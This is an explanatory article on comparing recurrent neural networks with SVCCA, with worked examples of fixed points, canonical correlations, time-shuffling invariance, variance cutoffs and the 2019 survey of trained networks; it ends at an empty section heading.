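# Comparing recurrent networks with SVCCA: what it misses about computation over time, and when static similarity is still informative

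## What is there to compare in a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Neuroscientists use RNNs as simplified models of brain circuits, and often need to compare them with one another or with recordings from an animal. A common method is Singular Vector Canonical Correlation Analysis (SVCCA), which scores how well linear maps can match one network's activity to another's. How much this score means depends on which properties two recurrent networks can share.

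One reason to compare networks is to learn whether training finds the same solution each time. Training rewards correct output but doesn't specify the mechanism, so two runs from different random weights may produce different solutions, and a finding about one network may not hold for another. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to see how much their solutions vary. The other main reason is to learn whether a model works the way a brain does. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, add related uses, such as asking whether two individual brains perform a computation in the same way.

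### The update rule

The hidden state h(t) is the vector of activations of all the internal units at step t. With N units it is a point in N-dimensional space. If x(t) is the input at that step, the whole network comes down to one rule, which Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, write as

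h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)).

The function F stays the same at every step. It combines an initial state h(0) with the first input to give h(1), then h(1) with the second input to give h(2), and so on. This sequence of states is a trajectory. At each step, the output is a weighted sum of the activations. In the simplest ("vanilla") version, F multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the input by another, adds a constant to each unit, and passes each total through a function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Gated designs such as the LSTM and the GRU fit the same formula, but their F has extra terms that control how much of the old state is kept.

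A feedforward network has no h(t−1), so it carries nothing over from one input to the next. It computes F₁(x), then F₂ of the result, and so on through its layers, usually with different weights in each. Its response to a given input is always the same, whereas a recurrent network's response can also depend on earlier inputs.

### Three bits of memory

The standard small example is the 3-bit flip-flop task, which *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) used to show how a trained network could be reverse-engineered. Three input channels are zero most of the time and occasionally pulse to −1 or +1. Each of three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels. The network must therefore be able to hold any one of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs, often over many steps with no input.

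A single recurrent unit can store one bit. One example is the unit h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1) + 3x(t)). With the input held at zero, a state of 0.5 goes to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95, and settles at about 0.96. This is a fixed point, meaning a state that the rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. It is stable because nearby states move towards it, and by symmetry there is another stable fixed point at about −0.96. Zero is an unstable fixed point, because a state of 0.01 goes to 0.02, then 0.04, and keeps moving away. If the state is at 0.96, an input pulse of −1 flips the bit by taking the state to about −0.8, from which it settles at −0.96. A pulse of −0.5 only takes the state down to 0.39, which is still positive, so it climbs back to 0.96.

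Three such units side by side hold three bits. Their 27 fixed points are all the combinations of 0.96, 0 and −0.96, and they form a cube. The eight at the corners are stable. The twelve in the middle of the edges are unstable in one direction, the six in the middle of the faces in two, and the one in the centre in all three. A fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is a saddle, and saddles direct nearby states toward different stable points. For example, a state near the middle of an edge moves to one of the two corners at its ends, and a small difference in where it starts can change which corner it reaches.

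Trained networks tend to arrive at something like this layout without anyone building it in. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units, searched for fixed points from 600 states along its trajectories, and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction. That is more than the twelve edges of a cube, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak increased the size of one pulse in small steps. The trajectory passed closer to a saddle with each step, until it crossed to the other side and settled into the other memory.

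The memory corners are the consistent part of the usual solution. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, trained piecewise-linear recurrent networks on two-bit and three-bit versions of the task. The networks that met their criterion for a minimal solution all had the corners in the right places. But the three-bit networks that met it through direct training had only about 24% of the saddles of a perfect grid, so the usual solution can vary a good deal between the corners.

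### What happens near a fixed point

Running a network forward finds its stable fixed points but not its saddles, because almost every trajectory near a saddle leaves it. Sussillo and Barak solved this by minimising a measure of speed. For a network that updates in discrete steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives this measure as q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², with x held constant. It is zero only at fixed points. Points where q is low but not zero are slow points, which can matter as much as fixed points over the length of a task.

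Close to a fixed point h*, a linear rule approximates the full one:

h(t) − h* ≈ J (h(t−1) − h*).

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of rates at which each unit's next value changes with each unit's present value. In one dimension, it is a single factor that multiplies a displacement at each step. With a factor of 0.5, a displacement of 1 shrinks to about a thousandth after ten steps, so the network loses the information. With a factor of 1, the displacement stays the same and the information is kept. With 1.1, it grows to 2.6 in ten steps. A factor slightly below 1 can still keep information long enough for a short task. At 0.99, a displacement takes 69 steps to halve, so nearly all of it remains after a five-step task.

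The one-unit flip-flop retains its bit even though its factor is only 0.17 at the two memory states (at zero it is 2). The bit is determined by which fixed point the state is near. Rapid decay protects it by shrinking displacements from that point, which are mostly noise. A factor of 1 preserves a graded quantity along with any disturbance to it.

In many dimensions, the eigenvalues of J play the role that the single factor plays in one dimension. Each belongs to a direction, or mode, that evolves independently of the others in the linear approximation. A mode decays if its eigenvalue has a size below 1, persists if the size is 1, and grows if it is above 1, so a saddle with one unstable direction has exactly one eigenvalue of size above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation at a speed set by their angle, so an angle of 18 degrees per step gives a full turn every twenty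 steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found such a pair in networks that generate sine waves. Each oscillation went around a slightly unstable fixed point, where the angle of the eigenvalues matched the requested frequency well.

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. This set can be a point, a line or a loop. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points, with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and smaller ones across it. It can hold a graded quantity such as a running total, but only if feedback cancels decay exactly. If the eigenvalue is 0.99 instead of 1, the total gradually decays. A ring attractor closes the row into a loop, so it can represent an angle such as the direction an animal's head is facing. The ring depends on symmetry in the weights, and if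 that symmetry degrades far enough, the ring breaks into separate points. On a limit cycle, the state keeps moving around a closed loop, as in the sine-wave networks.

### Recording a network

All of this assumes access to F. Nobody can write down F for a brain, and even for artificial networks most comparisons start from recorded activity. Researchers feed the network a set of test sequences, record every unit's activation at every step, and stack the results into a matrix with one row for each time step of each sequence and one column for each unit. Ostrow and colleagues tested 50-unit flip-flop networks on 64 input sequences. If each sequence lasted 100 steps, the matrix for one network would have 6,400 rows and 50 columns.

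When two networks receive the same sequences, their rows correspond, so row 812 is the same moment of the same trial in both. But unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other, and the networks may not even have the same number of units, so any comparison has to work without a given correspondence between columns. The matrix also contains only the states that F produced on those inputs, not F itself.

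### Behaviour, geometry and dynamics

Two flip-flop networks might share their input-output behaviour, so the same pulses produce the same outputs. They might share representational geometry, which is how their responses are arranged in activation space, including which responses lie close together and whether the eight memories form a cube or something flatter. Or they might share dynamics, the rule that takes each state to the next, including from states that no test input reached.

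Behaviour alone reveals very little about how a network computes. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a set delay after the input, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

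Memory is a more natural example. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, asked how a linear network can receive a single pulse and reproduce its size after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights keeps the value in one persistent mode, which is at the edge of stability when the delay is long enough. A solution with very little total activity instead passes the pulse down a long chain of units, each amplifying what it receives, so the signal is large only around the moment of readout. The signal grows along the chain even though every eigenvalue of a pure chain of this kind indicates decay, because eigenvalues describe long-run behavior and can mislead about the short run. Both networks perform the task, but the low-activity one is far more sensitive to noise, so the difference matters to anyone asking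 which one a brain uses.

Networks can also solve the flip-flop task without the cube of fixed points. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from trained 64-unit networks with the usual eight fixed points and changed the weights step by step in directions that barely affected the output. One of the resulting networks had no fixed points. Its hidden state kept drifting within eight separate regions, one for each memory, but mostly along directions that the readout ignores, so the outputs stayed steady. They also pushed some networks as far as possible from the original in geometry, and others in dynamics. All of them solved the task with accuracy above 0.999. However, one of the networks pushed towards different dynamics lost its memories when the stretches without input became longer than usual,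 so networks that behave the same on the tested inputs may behave differently on others.

Networks trained on the same task can differ in the coordinates they use. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) shows four training runs on the flip-flop task that each produced a cube-like structure, rotated differently in activation space. Few people would call a rotated cube a different computation, but it is harder to decide which transformations beyond rotation a comparison should also ignore.

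### When do two networks have the same dynamics?

There is no agreed answer. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) observes that researchers compare networks all the time but rarely discuss what exactly they mean by a "solution" or a "mechanism". The most common formal candidate comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Let f and g be the update rules of two networks, each with its input at a constant value, and let x now stand for a state of the first. The two are topologically conjugate if there is a relabelling h (a function here, no longer a hidden state) such that

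h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x.

Suppose a relabelling h maps the states of one network to the states of another, so that running the first network for one step and then relabelling gives the same state as relabelling first and then running the second. h must be reversible, and continuous in both directions so that neighbouring states remain neighbours. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that this condition captures the intuition behind "same computation", since it ignores the coordinates and depends only on whether the transition rule is the same. Fixed points map to fixed points, stable ones to stable ones, and a cycle of twenty steps to a cycle of twenty steps. If two cubes differ only by a rotation, h is that rotation.

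Two systems can be conjugate even if they forget at very different rates. Suppose f halves its state at each step and g divides its state by eight. With h(x) = x³, h(f(x)) and g(h(x)) both equal x³/8, so f and g are conjugate. A different power matches a factor of 0.5 to a factor of 0.99 in the same way, although after twenty steps the first has lost almost everything and the second has kept 82%. A factor of exactly 1 is conjugate to neither, because it leaves every state fixed while each of the others fixes only zero, even though it would be hard to distinguish from 0.99 over twenty steps. In a network with inputs, such as a flip-flop network, the same h has to work both during and between pulses. Otherwise, two networks could match in how they hold memories but differ in how they switch between them.

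Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, prefer a different criterion, smooth orbital equivalence, which applies to systems that run in continuous time. It requires the relabelling to be smooth in both directions and to carry trajectories onto trajectories, but the speed along them can differ. Systems that meet it have the same number and type of fixed points and limit cycles, which Chen and colleagues consider enough to say that the systems implement the same mechanism. Two networks that trace matching loops, one twice as fast as the other, would count as the same under this criterion but not under conjugacy. Conjugacy seems the better criterion for a network whose task is to produce a particular frequency.

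## How does SVCCA compute its score, and what happens to time?

SVCCA takes two matrices of recorded activity whose rows correspond, and measures how closely weighted sums of one network's units track weighted sums of the other's. It does not look for a relabelling that turns one network's update rule into the other's. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, mainly to compare layers of feedforward image networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues later used it on thousands of recurrent networks, and researchers still apply it to language models, as in *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026).

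"Deep Learning Dynamics" in the full title of the 2017 paper refers to how layers change over training, not how a hidden state changes through a sequence. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer at many points during training with the same layer at the end. Google's code repository for the method, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), also uses "learning dynamics" to mean how a network's layers converge through training.

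SVCCA represents each unit as a list of its responses, so recording n states gives a column of n numbers per unit. Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the subspace its units span, which is the set of all columns that weighted sums of those units can produce. Two networks with very different units can span the same subspace, and SVCCA then gives them a perfect score.

### From two matrices to one number

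Call the two matrices X and Y. The calculation starts by centring them, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. The covariances within and between the networks are then

Σ_XX = XᵀX / n, Σ_YY = YᵀY / n, Σ_XY = XᵀY / n.

Next, a singular value decomposition factors X into U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the states vary along them. The diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁, s₂, …, and the variance along direction i is sᵢ²/n. Each column of U lists the positions of the n states along one direction, rescaled so that the column has length 1. Raghu and colleagues keep the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, and do the same for Y. They drop the rest because they regard low-variance directions as mostly noise. For recurrent networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe a typical threshold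 of about 95%.

The 99% rule has two versions. The appendix of the 2017 paper applies it to the sum of the singular values, without squaring them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule in terms of variance explained, which is normally computed from the squared singular values. The unsquared version keeps at least as many directions as the squared one, and often more.

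Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then works on what is left. It looks for a set of weights a for one network and b for the other that make the correlation

ρ = aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a · bᵀΣ_YY b)

as high as possible. Then it looks for a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, that again correlate as highly as possible, and so on. There is no need for a trial-and-error search. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show that all the answers come from one matrix,

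K = Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2).

The two outer factors whiten the data by rescaling each network's activity so that it has variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions. The singular values of K are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, all between 0 and 1. They also equal the singular values of U_XᵀU_Y, where U_X and U_Y include only the retained columns.

The score is their average,

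SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_r) / r,

where r is the number of directions retained in whichever network retains fewer. Some studies change this last step. *Looking Inside LLMs*, for example, replaces the average with a sum of transformed correlations.

The score can be computed by hand for two networks with two units each and four time steps. Network A visits the states (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1). Network B visits the same states with the first coordinate tripled: (3,0), (0,1), (−3,0) and (0,−1). Each coordinate already has mean zero. In A, both coordinates have variance 1/2. In B, the variances are 9/2 and 1/2, so the second coordinate holds 10% of the total variance and either cut keeps it. The covariance between the two first coordinates is 3/2, and between the two second coordinates it is 1/2. Whitening divides 3/2 by √(1/2 × 9/2), which is also 3/2, and divides 1/2 by 1/2. Both correlations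 are therefore 1, which makes the score 1.

### Which differences leave the score unchanged?

The tripling disappears because CCA is invariant to invertible affine maps, meaning any reversible mixing and rescaling of the units plus a constant shift. Centring removes the shift. The mixing and rescaling replace X with XM, where M is an invertible matrix. Every weighted sum of the new columns is also a weighted sum of the old ones, and vice versa, so the highest reachable correlations are the same.

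This invariance is desirable because a later layer usually multiplies activations by a weight matrix, and as Kornblith and colleagues point out, that matrix can absorb M⁻¹ and leave the output unchanged. In a recurrent network, the update must change too. If the states become Mh, the update F(h, x) becomes M F(M⁻¹h, x), which undoes the mixing, applies the old rule and mixes again. The result is conjugate to the original, so a comparison of dynamics should also treat the two as the same.

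SVCCA has this invariance only in part, because rescaling can change which directions the SVD step keeps. Kornblith and colleagues state that the invariance holds only if the retained subspace stays the same. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in their networks. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer, which would leave plain CCA at 1, but the SVCCA score between a layer and its normalised version was slightly below 1.

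The invariance also has a cost. Once CCA has whitened the data, a direction with a hundredth of the variance counts as much as the largest one. Two networks that match only in their large directions can get the same score as two that match only in their small ones. Three related methods treat scale differently:

- Projection-weighted CCA replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which a correlation counts for more if its direction accounts for more of the first network's activity.
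- CKA equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and it ignores rotation and uniform scaling but not unequal stretching.
- Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

For networks A and B above, CKA is about 0.78, against an SVCCA score of 1.

### Too few samples

If researchers record one unit in each network at only two moments, and both units change, the correlation is 1 or −1 whatever the networks are doing, because two points always lie on a straight line. With more units, the same problem can occur even when there are more samples.

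Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose X and Y each have at least as many units as samples, and their rows are linearly independent. Adding independent rows to both until they are square and invertible gives X′ and Y′. Then M = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XM = Y, so any index that is invariant to invertible linear maps must give X and Y the same score against any third matrix. For CCA that score is 1. The columns of each centred matrix span the space of all lists of n numbers with mean zero, so the two subspaces are identical and the score carries no information about the networks.

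Scores are inflated well before this limit. The tutorial for the SVCCA code, reproduced as notebook.community's *Introduction*, compares 100 units of random noise with 50 units of independent noise over 2,000 samples. The true correlations are all zero, but the average measured correlation is 0.21. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, describe the theory behind this, which goes back to a 1980 result by Wachter. When the numbers of units and samples grow in proportion, most of the measured correlations between independent data do not approach zero.

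The tutorial recommends having five to ten times as many samples as units. Its noise example had twenty times as many samples as the larger set had units, so the ratio alone isn't enough, and the tutorial also recommends computing a baseline from data that should show no similarity. Dropping directions makes real similarity much easier to distinguish from noise. When the tutorial compared the second hidden layers, of 500 units each, in two networks trained on handwritten digits, plain CCA with 10,000 samples gave 0.41, against 0.19 for noise. Keeping only 20 directions gave 0.73, against 0.04 for noise.

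Consecutive states of a recurrent network resemble each other, so they don't count as independent samples. Suppose two unrelated one-unit networks each carry over 99% of their state at every step and receive independent noise. The variance of the chance correlation between them is larger than it would be for independent samples by a factor of (1 + 0.99²)/(1 − 0.99²), or about 100. A run of 6,400 steps is therefore equivalent to about 64 independent samples. If each network had 50 such units, there would be hardly more samples than units, and plain CCA could give two unrelated networks a very high score. A baseline of random noise would not reveal this problem, because the noise doesn't drift slowly as the states do. A safer baseline pairs each sequence in one network with a different sequence in the other and keeps the time steps within each sequence in order.

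### Shuffling the time steps

The order of the rows matters for judging a score, but it has no effect on the score itself. Written out, the covariance between the networks is a sum over time steps,

Σ_XY = (1/n) Σₜ x(t) y(t)ᵀ,

where x(t) and y(t) here are the centred states of the two networks at step t. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In matrix form, reordering the rows of both matrices in the same way means multiplying each by a permutation matrix P. Since PᵀP is the identity,

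(PX)ᵀ(PY) = XᵀPᵀPY = XᵀY.

Applying the same permutation P to the rows of X and Y leaves the column means, Σ_XX, Σ_YY and Σ_XY unchanged. The SVD of PX is (PU) S Vᵀ, which has the same singular values and directions as the SVD of X, so truncation keeps the same subspace. Every canonical correlation is therefore unchanged. The same argument covers projection-weighted CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, which is why all of them are static comparisons. Reordering only one matrix would break the pairing between rows and change the score.

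In the small example, network A goes from (1,0) to (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1). Each step is a quarter turn, which is a linear update. Swapping the second and third rows in both networks changes A's sequence to (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1), (0,−1), but both correlations are still 1. No linear update can produce this new order, because a linear rule that sends (1,0) to (−1,0) must send (−1,0) back to (1,0), not to (0,1). Adding a constant to the rule would allow these three steps, but not a fourth that returns to the start.

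Shuffling the states in both matrices in the same way leaves the SVCCA score unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on which states follow which. A smooth rotation around a circle can therefore get the same score as a sequence that jumps back and forth across it.

The rows can still contain information about the past. The hidden state of a flip-flop network depends on pulses from many steps earlier, and if two networks hold the same bit at the same moment, SVCCA can detect this. It can show that both networks hold the memory without showing how either one maintains it.

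### The same batch, one step later

One way to account for time is to compare a network's states at two different steps. Researchers run the network many times from different starting states, then put the states at step t into one matrix, H, and the states of the same runs at step t+1 into another, H′. A high score between H and H′ does not necessarily mean that the network holds its state steady.

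For a linear network it means nothing of the kind. If every run receives the same input, the update is h(t+1) = Wh(t) + c, where c is a constant. Stacking the runs as rows gives

H′ = HWᵀ + the same constant row for every run.

If W is invertible, H′ is an invertible affine transformation of H. CCA is invariant to such transformations, so every correlation is 1, as long as the starting states vary in all directions and there are enough runs.

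W could halve the differences between runs at each step, rotate them without changing their size, or double them. In all three cases the score is 1 after one step and still 1 after ten, because applying an invertible matrix ten times is also an invertible map. In a noisy recording, the network that halves the differences would eventually score lower, but only once its signal was too small to distinguish from the noise.

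The 99% variance cutoff complicates this for updates that scale directions by different amounts. Take two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, and an update that shrinks the first by a factor of 400 and leaves the second alone. SVCCA keeps only the first coordinate before the update and only the second afterwards, so the score is 0, although plain CCA would still give 1. Halving, doubling and rotating don't cause this problem because they leave the shares of variance unchanged.

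### Experiments on rotations and language models

Morcos and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind in what they call a preliminary investigation. They distinguish time measured in training steps, which change a recurrent network's weights, from time measured in sequence steps, which change only its state. Most of their work on recurrent networks concerns training steps, and an appendix covers sequence steps.

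One experiment used a linear network whose recurrent matrix was a random rotation. It ran the network 1,000 times from random starting states with no input, and compared the states at each step with the states at the last step. CCA treated all the steps as equivalent. Cosine distance and Euclidean distance, which compare the states directly without first aligning them, mostly failed to detect the relation. Invertible linear transformations don't change CCA's score, so any other invertible recurrent matrix would have produced the same CCA result, including one that made the network forget.

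The second network added a nonlinear part:

h(t+1) = W_rot h(t) + α σ(W_rand h(t)) + b.

Here W_rot is a random rotation, W_rand is a matrix of random numbers, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. Even at α = 100, the steps still scored as similar under CCA, while the other two distances largely failed to detect the similarity. But α measures only the size of the nonlinear part, which can be large and still bend the map very little across the states of the different runs. If a sigmoid is on the same flat part of its curve in every run, it adds nearly the same constant to all of them, and centring removes that constant. This may explain some of the result, so the result alone doesn't show that CCA copes with strong nonlinearity.

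Morcos and colleagues then studied LSTMs trained to predict text from two standard datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They divided the text into stretches of 20 tokens (roughly, words) and collected the hidden states into one matrix for each position in the stretch. They compared each matrix with the one for the twentieth position, so matching rows came from the same stretch of text, up to 19 tokens apart. To their surprise, the hidden state varied a great deal, and even CCA similarity was low until late in the stretch. They took this as a sign that the hidden state varies nonlinearly when the inputs keep changing.

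A linear network could have given a similar result. Consider a single unit with the linear update h(t) = 0.8h(t−1) + x(t), where the inputs are independent of one another. The correlation between its states k steps apart is 0.8ᵏ, which is 0.33 after five steps and 0.01 after nineteen. The correlation falls because each run receives different new inputs that can't be predicted from the earlier state.

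Morcos and colleagues recognised that the new inputs might be responsible, so they also repeated a single input for 20 steps, starting at different points in the text, such as after 1% or 10%. When the repetition started early, the states at different steps were highly similar by CCA but, again, not by the other distances. When it started late, the CCA distance rose markedly. They interpret this to mean that the recurrent dynamics are close to linear after a short history and less so after a long one.

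This is a better test, because differences in the new inputs can no longer lower the score. The late result suggests that, after a long history, no single invertible linear map carries the states from one step to another. The early result is consistent with an approximately linear update, but it doesn't show whether the LSTM is keeping its earlier state, rotating it or steadily forgetting it. Telling these apart would require estimating the map itself, including its eigenvalues.

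### What a perfect score implies

A serious objection to the shuffling argument is that SVCCA still uses the pairing of rows between the two networks, even though it ignores their order. If the match is perfect, that pairing is enough to recover the order.

Suppose two networks have the same number of units and receive the same input sequences, and researchers record every step. Call their states h(t) and g(t), and their update rules F and G. There are many more samples than units, each network's states vary in all directions, and nobody drops any directions. If every canonical correlation is 1, the two sets of columns span the same subspace, and so there is an invertible affine map L with g(t) = L(h(t)) at every recorded step. It follows that

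G(L(h(t−1)), x(t)) = G(g(t−1), x(t)) = g(t) = L(h(t)) = L(F(h(t−1), x(t))).

Together, the first and last expressions give the condition for conjugacy, with L as the relabelling. In the four-state example, L triples the first coordinate. Network A's rule sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and B's sends (x, y) to (−3y, x/3), which is the same quarter turn in stretched coordinates.

Shuffling both matrices doesn't undermine this, because L still matches them row by row, and anyone with the time labels can put the rows back in order. Godara and colleagues object that geometric methods compare the shapes of trajectories, not the rules that generate them. That correctly describes the calculation, but when the match is perfect and the inputs are the same, the two rules must correspond on every state the networks visited. The score alone doesn't show what the shared rule is.

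Trained networks hardly ever match perfectly, and the argument weakens quickly once they don't. Let e(t) = g(t) − L(h(t)) be the error that remains at step t. To a first approximation, the two update rules then disagree by

e(t) − J e(t−1),

where J is the Jacobian of the second network. If J greatly amplifies some direction, a small error in the states can go with a large difference between the rules. And the errors need not be small. A correlation of 0.95 sounds high, but it leaves an error with a standard deviation 31% as large as that of the coordinate itself. Near a saddle in a flip-flop network, an error of that size could decide which memory the state settles into.

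The average can also hide where the mismatch is. Twenty correlations of 0.95 give a score of 0.95, and so do nineteen correlations of 1 and one of 0. In the second case, the unmatched direction might be the one that controls the next state.

Even a perfect match covers only the states that the networks visited. A's four states could come from a pure rotation, in which a small disturbance lasts forever, or from a limit cycle that corrects it. Two networks can therefore have identical trajectories but different recurrent dynamics. In a flip-flop network, the test sequences produce many states near the memories and few near the saddle points that direct switching between memories.

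SVCCA's score can also miss useful directions that only the larger of two networks has. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer with 50 directions and a second layer with 200, of which 50 match the first layer perfectly. The other 150 may be noise or may be useful, and the paper presents the variance cut as the way to tell, since it would remove noise and keep useful directions. The number of directions retained would then differ, but the score would be 1 in both cases, because the average divides by the smaller number of directions, which is 50 either way. In a recurrent network, the extra directions could hold a memory that the smaller network lacks.

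The cut can also remove a memory. A network might follow a strongly varying input along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and store a bit along another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bit accounts for 0.0025/1.0025 of the variance, or 0.25%, so a 99% cut drops it. A second network that follows the same input but has no memory would then get a score of 1 against the first. The bit can still matter to the output, because a readout weight of 20 gives it the same standard deviation as the input signal. The SVCCA tutorial warns that treating low-variance directions as noise may be wrong in some settings, and gives saturating units as an example.

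A looser threshold makes this more likely. Next to a direction with a standard deviation of 1, a 99% cut removes a second direction if its standard deviation is below about 0.10, and a 95% cut removes it below about 0.23. Whether the singular values are squared also matters. Without squaring, the bit's share is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, so the 99% cut keeps it but the 95% cut removes it. If one group squares the singular values and another doesn't, both could report that they kept 99% of the variance, but only the second would have included the memory in the comparison.

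## Can networks with the same dynamics get a low score?

Two networks can apply the same rule to the same quantity and still score low if they represent that quantity through different nonlinear functions. Take two four-unit networks that track an angle a, which advances by a fixed amount s at each time step. The first represents the angle as (cos a, sin a, cos 2a, sin 2a), and the second as (cos a, sin a, cos 3a, sin 3a). Each network computes its next state by reading the angle off its first two units, adding s, and setting all four units to match the new angle.

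These networks are topologically conjugate. We can convert a state of the first network into a state of the second by taking the angle a from the first two units and replacing cos 2a and sin 2a with cos 3a and sin 3a. The conversion is invertible, and the result is the same whether we apply it before or after a step of the network. It also extends to states in which the last two units have been disturbed, as long as it carries the disturbance over unchanged.

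If the recorded angles cover the circle evenly, every unit has variance 1/2, and cos a, sin a, cos 2a, sin 2a, cos 3a and sin 3a are uncorrelated. Σ_XX and Σ_YY are then half the identity matrix, while Σ_XY has 1/2 in its first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The canonical correlations are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean, the SVCCA score, is 0.5. The variance cut makes no difference, because all four directions in each network have equal variance.

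The score can even be zero. A network with units (cos 2a, sin 2a, cos 3a, sin 3a) still determines the angle, since a is the difference between 3a and 2a, but its units have no linear relationship to those of a network with units (cos a, sin a). Conjugacy allows any continuous, reversible relabelling, whereas SVCCA allows only linear ones. The relationship here is nonlinear. For example, cos 3a equals 4cos³a − 3cos a, which is not a weighted sum of cos a and sin a.

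The activation function alone can produce this kind of difference. Suppose a network has many units whose preferred angles p are spaced evenly around the circle, and each unit responds with f(cos(a − p)). If f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the activity contains cos a and sin a, plus cosines and sines of even multiples of a. The first pair holds 84% of the variance, and cos 2a and sin 2a hold 15%. If f(x) = tanh(2x), only odd multiples appear, with 97% of the variance in the first pair and about 3% in cos 3a and sin 3a. Keeping 99% of the variance leaves four directions in each network and gives a score of 0.5 again. Keeping 95% drops the 3a pair from the tanh network, so the average covers only two directions and the score is 1.

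### The 2019 survey

Maheswaranathan and colleagues wanted to know which properties of trained networks depend on design choices like this one and which the task determines. They combined four architectures (vanilla, LSTM, GRU and a simpler gated design, the UGRNN) with two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They tuned the training settings separately for each of the 96 configurations, then trained each configuration from 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task.

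The first task was the three-bit flip-flop. In the second, the network had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. The third was context-dependent integration, in which the network received two streams of noise and a signal that marked one of them as relevant. It had to output the running total of that stream over 30 steps. The networks reached low error on all three tasks, except that LSTMs with ReLU did not train well on sine waves, so the survey excludes them from that task.

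Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran SVCCA on pairs of networks and used one minus the score as a distance. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which places the networks on a plane so that the distances between them roughly match the measured ones.

To compare dynamics, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched each network for fixed points and slow points, holding the frequency or context signal constant and setting the pulses and noise to zero. In the flip-flop networks, they started 100 runs close to each fixed point and recorded which fixed point the network moved to. The results form a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as arrows. A stable fixed point only has an arrow to itself, while a saddle has arrows to nearby stable points. They measured the distance between two networks as the Euclidean distance between their tables of probabilities.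 The fixed points must be in the same order in both tables, so they sorted the points by the output each one produces.

The graph leaves out where the fixed points are in activation space, what path the network takes between them and how fast it moves. Two flip-flop networks that bend the same cube in different ways would therefore have the same graph.

On the flip-flop task, SVCCA separated the networks by architecture and by activation function, even though all of them traced out roughly the corners of a cube and had very similar graphs. SVCCA also separated the networks on the sine-wave task, although every design had one slightly unstable fixed point per frequency. The speed of rotation around that point varied slightly but consistently between architectures.

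In the integration networks, the fixed points lay along approximate line attractors, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues built the graphs by linking each fixed point to its nearest neighbours. SVCCA separated the networks by architecture and activation function, as before. The graphs grouped by activation function, but not strongly by architecture.

CKA produced similar groupings by architecture. This kind of map shows only relative distances, so the groups can look far apart even if every pair of networks has a high score. In the ReLU and tanh example above, CKA would be about 0.98, but a map of many such networks could still show two clearly separate groups.

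The most worrying result for SVCCA came from a control in which Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the integration inputs to trained vanilla networks and untrained ones, which have random weights and can't do the task. In one set of four networks, the trained tanh network had a higher average correlation with both untrained networks than with the trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were closer to each other than to tanh networks.

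A likely reason is that a random network's activity still contains a filtered copy of its inputs, distorted by its activation function. SVCCA can match this copy to a trained network's activity, so two networks that both integrate can score lower than a pair in which only one does.

### How universal are the dynamics?

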